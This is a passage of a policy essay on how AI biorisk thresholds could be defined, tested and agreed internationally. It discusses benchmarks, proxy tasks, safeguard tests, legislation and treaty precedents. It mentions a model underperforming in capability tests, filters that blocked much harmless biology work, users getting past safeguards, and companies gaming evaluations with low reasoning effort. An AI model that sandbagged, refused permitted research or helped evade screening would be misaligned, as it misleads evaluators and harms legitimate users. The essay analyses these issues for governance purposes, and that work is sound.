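A benchmark does not need hundreds of participants because the model answers the questions itself. A company can run it on every new version within days and use the same questions to compare models with each other and over time. But many benchmarks are no longer useful for these comparisons because the best models now get nearly every question right. Epoch AI reported in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* that this had quickly happened to all the publicly described benchmarks, including those that focus on practical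 laboratory skills.

In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study from August, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the tasks that are still informative. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each task's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A task is most informative when the test-taker has an even chance of getting it right. In the common version of the method, such a task provides about five times as much information as an otherwise similar one that the test-taker gets right 95% of the time.

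Ellison and colleagues found that many tasks were no longer informative, but a harder set still separated stronger models from weaker ones. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risk. An average over a whole benchmark could hide these gains, since scores on the easy tasks would barely change. A company that uses benchmarks to decide when to run a human trial would do better to track scores on the harder set.

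A benchmark score doesn't measure uplift. In Zhang's study, models working alone often outscored novices who were using models, so a high score can overstate how much the system helps a novice. Some scores may also not reflect a working result. Anthropic plans to retire a test in which models design DNA to get past gene-synthesis companies' screening, because it doubts that a good score means the design would function.

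### Harmless substitutes

Researchers can't test the dangerous task itself, because making a biological weapon is illegal even as an experiment and would create the hazard that the threshold is supposed to prevent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by international experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites legal restrictions as a reason evidence in this field is limited. Researchers instead use proxy tasks, which require similar skills but have a harmless result. In one Anthropic exercise, for example, biologists planned how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease.

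A proxy task can be easier or harder than a real attack. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory, while an attacker would have to find equipment and materials without attracting attention. But the study's participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and had no strong reason to persist. Nobody knows whether these differences cancel out, so a threshold such as "a ten-point rise" would have to specify the proxy task as well as the number.

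### Tests of the model, its safeguards and its users

Benchmarks and expert questioning are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do. They work properly only if the model attempts the tasks fully, because a tester could mistake a refusal for inability. Anthropic therefore ran several of its Mythos 5.1 tests on a version without the usual safeguards, and found that even this version occasionally refused or underperformed.

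A safeguard evaluation measures whether people can get dangerous help from the product the company releases. A model may have a dangerous ability that almost no user can reach, or a modest one available to everybody. Hong's trial used models without filters, so it can't distinguish these cases. It estimates what the models could do for novices if the safeguards failed.

Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in overcoming the models' safeguards, and concluded that the safeguards hardly reduced misuse. The figure is worrying, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because the participants were answering test questions about biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and a filter might reasonably allow many of those questions. To learn whether safeguards would stop an attacker, testers need people who openly pursue a forbidden goal and keep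 trying after the model refuses.

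## Whether countries could agree on one definition

An international agreement would need common wording, a common test, a rule for inconclusive results, and a body that decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Wording is the easiest of these to settle, as long as it stays general. More than 35 experts signed the AIxBio Global Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025), including researchers from Tsinghua and Tianjin universities in China, Stanford, MIT, and Anthropic. They agreed that AI could make biological agents easier to build and the worst agents more harmful, perhaps leading to an event as damaging as COVID-19 or much worse. They did not set a limit on how much easier AI could make building an agent before the risk became unacceptable.

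### Banning a purpose or setting a number

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, sets no threshold. Its members, now nearly 190 countries, promise never to develop or keep biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, so the same flask can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons programme. This wording has covered fifty years of new biotechnology without amendment, but a purpose is hard to check. The members never agreed on a system of inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after it joined.

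A similar rule for AI would forbid anyone to build or supply a system in order to help make weapons. Few governments would object, since a state that trained a model for its own weapons programme would arguably be breaking the convention already. But because the rule depends on purpose, it would miss the case that most worries developers, in which a company trains a general model for peaceful use and a customer misuses it.

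The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, so it had to decide how much missing material would matter. It calls this a "significant quantity", defined as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded", and sets it at 8 kilograms for plutonium. Critics think the figure is too high. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms, and in the 1990s the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued for a figure of about 1 kilogram. The usual defence is that the agency assumed a country would be making its first weapon and would lose some material along the way. Like an AI threshold, the figure therefore depends on what kind of actor is assumed.

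Inspectors have nevertheless planned their work around the 8-kilogram figure for decades. This works partly because the figure only sets how large a diversion they must be able to detect, and doesn't permit a country to divert 7 kilograms. Governments might similarly accept a somewhat arbitrary number for AI if crossing it led only to closer scrutiny. But a kilogram is the same in every country, whereas a ten-point rise in success depends on the participants, the task and the baseline. Training compute is the closest AI equivalent to weight, but it is a poor guide to biological capability.

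### Wording already in law

California and the European Union have both legislated without settling how much help from a model is too much. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on the most capable models, defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size, which must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve one of several kinds of conduct by a model. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), one of these is "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological or other weapon of mass destruction.

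The law gives a number for the harm but doesn't quantify the model's help, so "expert-level" could mean the quality of a single answer or the ability to guide someone through a whole project. The law provides part of a baseline by excluding information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI model, which means another company's chatbot doesn't count as an existing source. The exclusion is harder to apply to troubleshooting, where a model combines public facts to solve one user's problem.

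California's definition also covers far smaller harms than some company thresholds do. An attack that injured 51 people would qualify, while Anthropic's upper threshold concerns consequences comparable to those of COVID-19. Two governments could both adopt the phrase "expert-level assistance" but apply it to very different scales of harm.

The European Commission describes the danger as "lowering barriers for the development of chemical or biological weapons", in a statement quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), whose safety chapter applies to providers of the most advanced models, according to its drafters on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Unlike California's definition, the code includes a presumption for cases of doubt. Signatories accept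 that they will often need state-of-the-art safety measures "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" by simpler means.

In both places, companies decide for themselves what level of capability or risk is too high. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company frameworks served as a foundation for these laws. The frameworks' vagueness has therefore carried over into legislation, and regulators can mostly check only whether a company stayed within limits it set for itself.

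Chinese organisations have adopted a similar structure. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published a framework in July 2025 that covers biological threats and sets red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines for early warnings. After testing leading models, the laboratory reported that it could not rule out that most had reached the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. American companies described their own results in almost the same words that summer.

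### Whether two countries' tests measure the same thing

Evaluators from China, the EU, the UK and the US now have a forum for comparing their methods. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, launched it in 2026 with Concordia AI and with technical input from SecureBio. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* explains why results that seem to be about the same model can conflict. A score depends on the model's instructions, tools and any safeguards, and on how the evaluators marked the answers. Setting a model's reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max" can change its score, and evaluators don't always report which setting they used. If one country's laboratory tested at "high" and another's at "max", their governments might argue about the model because of a difference caused by the setting.

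The group plans a standard template for reporting such details. Better reporting would show when two laboratories had tested different systems, but NTI cautions that such reporting cannot establish that two methods measure the same ability. A low score is also weak evidence that a system lacks an ability unless the test was sensitive to that ability.

In another planned exercise, more directly relevant to a treaty, participants will each decide what the same real or hypothetical finding implies for safeguards and release. They will then work out whether they disagree about the evidence, the threat model, or how much risk justifies action. If Chinese and American evaluators interpreted the evidence the same way but disagreed about how much risk justifies action, better tests would not resolve their disagreement.

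NTI has kept the group's role narrow, so the group will not certify models, audit company frameworks or make release decisions. Participants may discuss only information that is lawfully public, so they cannot exchange unpublished test questions or results. These limits probably make it easier for rivals to take part, and they reduce the risk of spreading harmful knowledge. However, developers often withhold the most sensitive parts of their biological tests, and another government would need those parts to check a disputed result.

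An agreement would also have to specify what the test applies to. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. A treaty that limited what a model can do would apply equally to both. If it instead limited the help the public can get, Fable might comply, and whether Mythos did might depend on how well Anthropic vets its customers.

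### Who has to prove what

Most of the important decisions so far have followed inconclusive tests. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its lower threshold, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. In July, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as if it could. In August, Google added precautions to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after its tests set off an early warning. All three companies took precautions without waiting for proof of danger. A treaty could require developers to do the same, or it could require precautions only after such proof.

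| Rule | After an inconclusive test | If that turns out to be a mistake | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precautionary | The company adds safeguards | It has restricted a harmless model | The company, its customers, and biologists whose legitimate questions the safeguards block |
| Proof of danger | The company carries on as before | It has left a dangerous model available | Anyone an attack reaches, in any country |

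The choice between these rules can matter more than the threshold itself. Suppose a treaty defined "significant" as a doubling of novices' success rate. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no statistically significant effect but could not exclude a doubling. The models in that trial would therefore need safeguards under the precautionary rule but not under the other, even though both sides accepted the same definition and data. Most results would be similarly inconclusive, because trials large enough to settle the matter are rarely practical.

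A simple calculation helps in choosing between the rules. A measure is worth taking when

probability that the model is over the threshold × harm prevented if it is > cost of the measure

Suppose, to use invented figures, that safeguards cost $1 billion a year in delayed research and lost business, and would prevent $50 billion of expected harm a year if the model were over the threshold. The safeguards are worth having if there is more than a 2% chance that the model is over the threshold. If the only effective measure were to withdraw the model, at a cost of $25 billion, the chance would have to exceed 50%. The case for precaution is therefore strong when the response is a filter and much weaker when it is a halt to development.

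Both kinds of error do harm. Fable 5 blocked about 85% fewer biology requests after Anthropic loosened its safeguards in August 2026, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic wanted to reduce false alarms, which suggests that the earlier filters had stopped much harmless work. The company still blocked fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* illustrates the difficulty with captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. It also warns that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. A month later, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that the company had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that "could support biological weapons development".

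Governments would weigh these consequences differently. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, so those two countries would bear much of the commercial cost of precaution. A country without such companies would give up less, perhaps only some access to research tools, but would be just as exposed to an epidemic. The two groups could therefore prefer different rules even if they agreed on every test result.

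### From thresholds to arguments about risk

Anthropic's experience suggests that doubt about biological risk can last a long time. The company had hoped that thresholds set in advance would give the whole industry clear points at which to act together. When it revised its policy in February 2026, it acknowledged what it called a "zone of ambiguity", according to *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*. Karnofsky (2026), who led the revision, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that in May 2025 the company could no longer make a good enough case that the biological risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

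Karnofsky concludes that it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that companies would cross while there was still time to prevent serious risk, but late enough for the evidence to win support for global action. This is a serious problem for any treaty, because evidence that persuades a cautious company to add filters may not persuade a government to restrain its own industry.

The revised policy relies more on arguments about overall risk. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic now publishes a risk assessment every three to six months. It also recommends that all developers whose models reach certain capabilities give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. An argument can include evidence that a single score leaves out, such as how well the safeguards work. But the recommendation still uses the word "significantly", now to describe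 risk instead of help, and countries would find it no easier to agree on what it means.

The change did address a bad incentive. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could have forced it to adopt very costly protections or even to pause. A treaty with heavy penalties would give governments a similar reason to be lenient with their own companies.

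Anthropic's recent decisions show that the exact wording of a definition can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. The company judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the upper threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That statement is consistent with being below Anthropic's threshold, which depends on whether a model can replace scarce specialists, but it would admit a violation of a treaty that prohibited significant uplift to such actors.

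The company reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November, treating both as over the lower threshold and below the upper one. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had introduced for Fable 5. The results Mowshowitz quotes for Mythos 5.2 could support either side. In the planning exercise, 27 of 32 participants thought that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But the model also showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how novel an idea was. The participants' answers would worry someone who required proof that the model was safe, but someone who required proof that it was dangerous could point to these failures as a reason for doubt.

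One way to narrow the dispute is to decide beforehand how to respond to partial evidence. The 2026 essay *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes that companies commit in advance to the margins that would trigger extra precautions. Assessors would still need judgement, but they would have less room to reinterpret a result after seeing it. Governments might also accept several small steps more easily than one large one.

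### Who would decide

Each company now judges its own models, often by methods that outsiders would struggle to repeat. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that the decision was based mostly on exercises with expert and non-expert participants. Another government would have to recruit similar experts and might get different opinions. The review calls for third-party tests and an independent risk assessment.

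Companies can also change the definition they apply. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's revised upper threshold excludes help with novel weapons unless it replaces scarce experts. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, but a treaty would be of little use if each party could revise its terms alone.

If a decision relies on safeguards, somebody needs to check that they are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in safeguards that lasted eleven months, until April 2026, and that Anthropic disclosed in its own risk report. An international body would need to be able to find such a gap without waiting for the company to report it.

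Weapons treaties offer two models for such a body. The IAEA's inspectors report to a board of 35 governments, which can vote that a country has broken its obligations. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a country that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and three other powers hold vetoes. Russia used this procedure against the United States and Ukraine in 2022, and the Council declined to open an investigation. Using the second model for AI would let the United States and China, which have the most important AI companies, veto investigations.

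The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* describes a third possibility, which experts discussed at the Athens Roundtable, an annual AI governance meeting, in London in December 2025. Governments would set acceptable levels of risk and license private organisations to check companies against them. A company that failed could lose its licence to operate. This might work within one country, much as private laboratories already certify electrical goods. Across borders, each government would have to trust certifiers licensed by the others and let them run tests that could reveal dangerous information.

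### Agreeing now or waiting for a better measure

Some campaigners want governments to agree on a broad prohibition first and work out the details later. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 with the support of 12 Nobel laureates, asked for an international agreement by the end of 2026. Its supporters argue that AI improves in small steps, so there may never be an obvious moment of alarm, and that governments need to set a limit before the danger arrives.

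Biology seems a good place to start because countries have already renounced biological weapons. The Future Society reports that several participants in London preferred to build on the existing weapons conventions, partly through court rulings, instead of negotiating new and possibly weaker treaties. Governments have also made a vague promise more specific before. In 1985 they signed a convention on the ozone layer that set no limits on any chemical. Two years later in Montreal they agreed on the first cuts, which they then tightened until most of the chemicals were phased out.

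However, governments could count the tonnes of each chemical that factories produced. The biological red line that participants discussed in London is less precise. It would forbid AI systems from giving any information that "can assist malicious actors" in developing biological weapons. Read literally, this would stop AI systems from teaching much of an undergraduate biology course, but a loose reading would forbid almost nothing, because a company could say that the information was already public or that its model added little. A government could use the literal reading to accuse a rival's company and the loose one to defend its own. Companies could also evade the line by testing their models with low reasoning effort or by choosing a baseline that made the uplift look small.

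A threshold set too early can also discredit later warnings. In 2019, OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared misuse. Much more capable successors turned out to be safe enough for general use, and a treaty banning them would probably have lost support.

The objections are strongest against a red line with automatic penalties. A broad prohibition could still be a useful basis for sharing test results and asking questions, as long as governments did not treat it as a measurement. Many participants in London warned that red lines could remain purely symbolic without technical verification. Participants broadly agreed that the practical route was to align national rules gradually, for example through model laws and conditions on public purchasing.

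Politics also favours this gradual route. According to The Future Society, competition between the United States and China makes new binding treaties on AI less likely, and governments worried about their economies are likely to avoid binding limits. The strategic value of such weapons gives states another reason not to restrain themselves.
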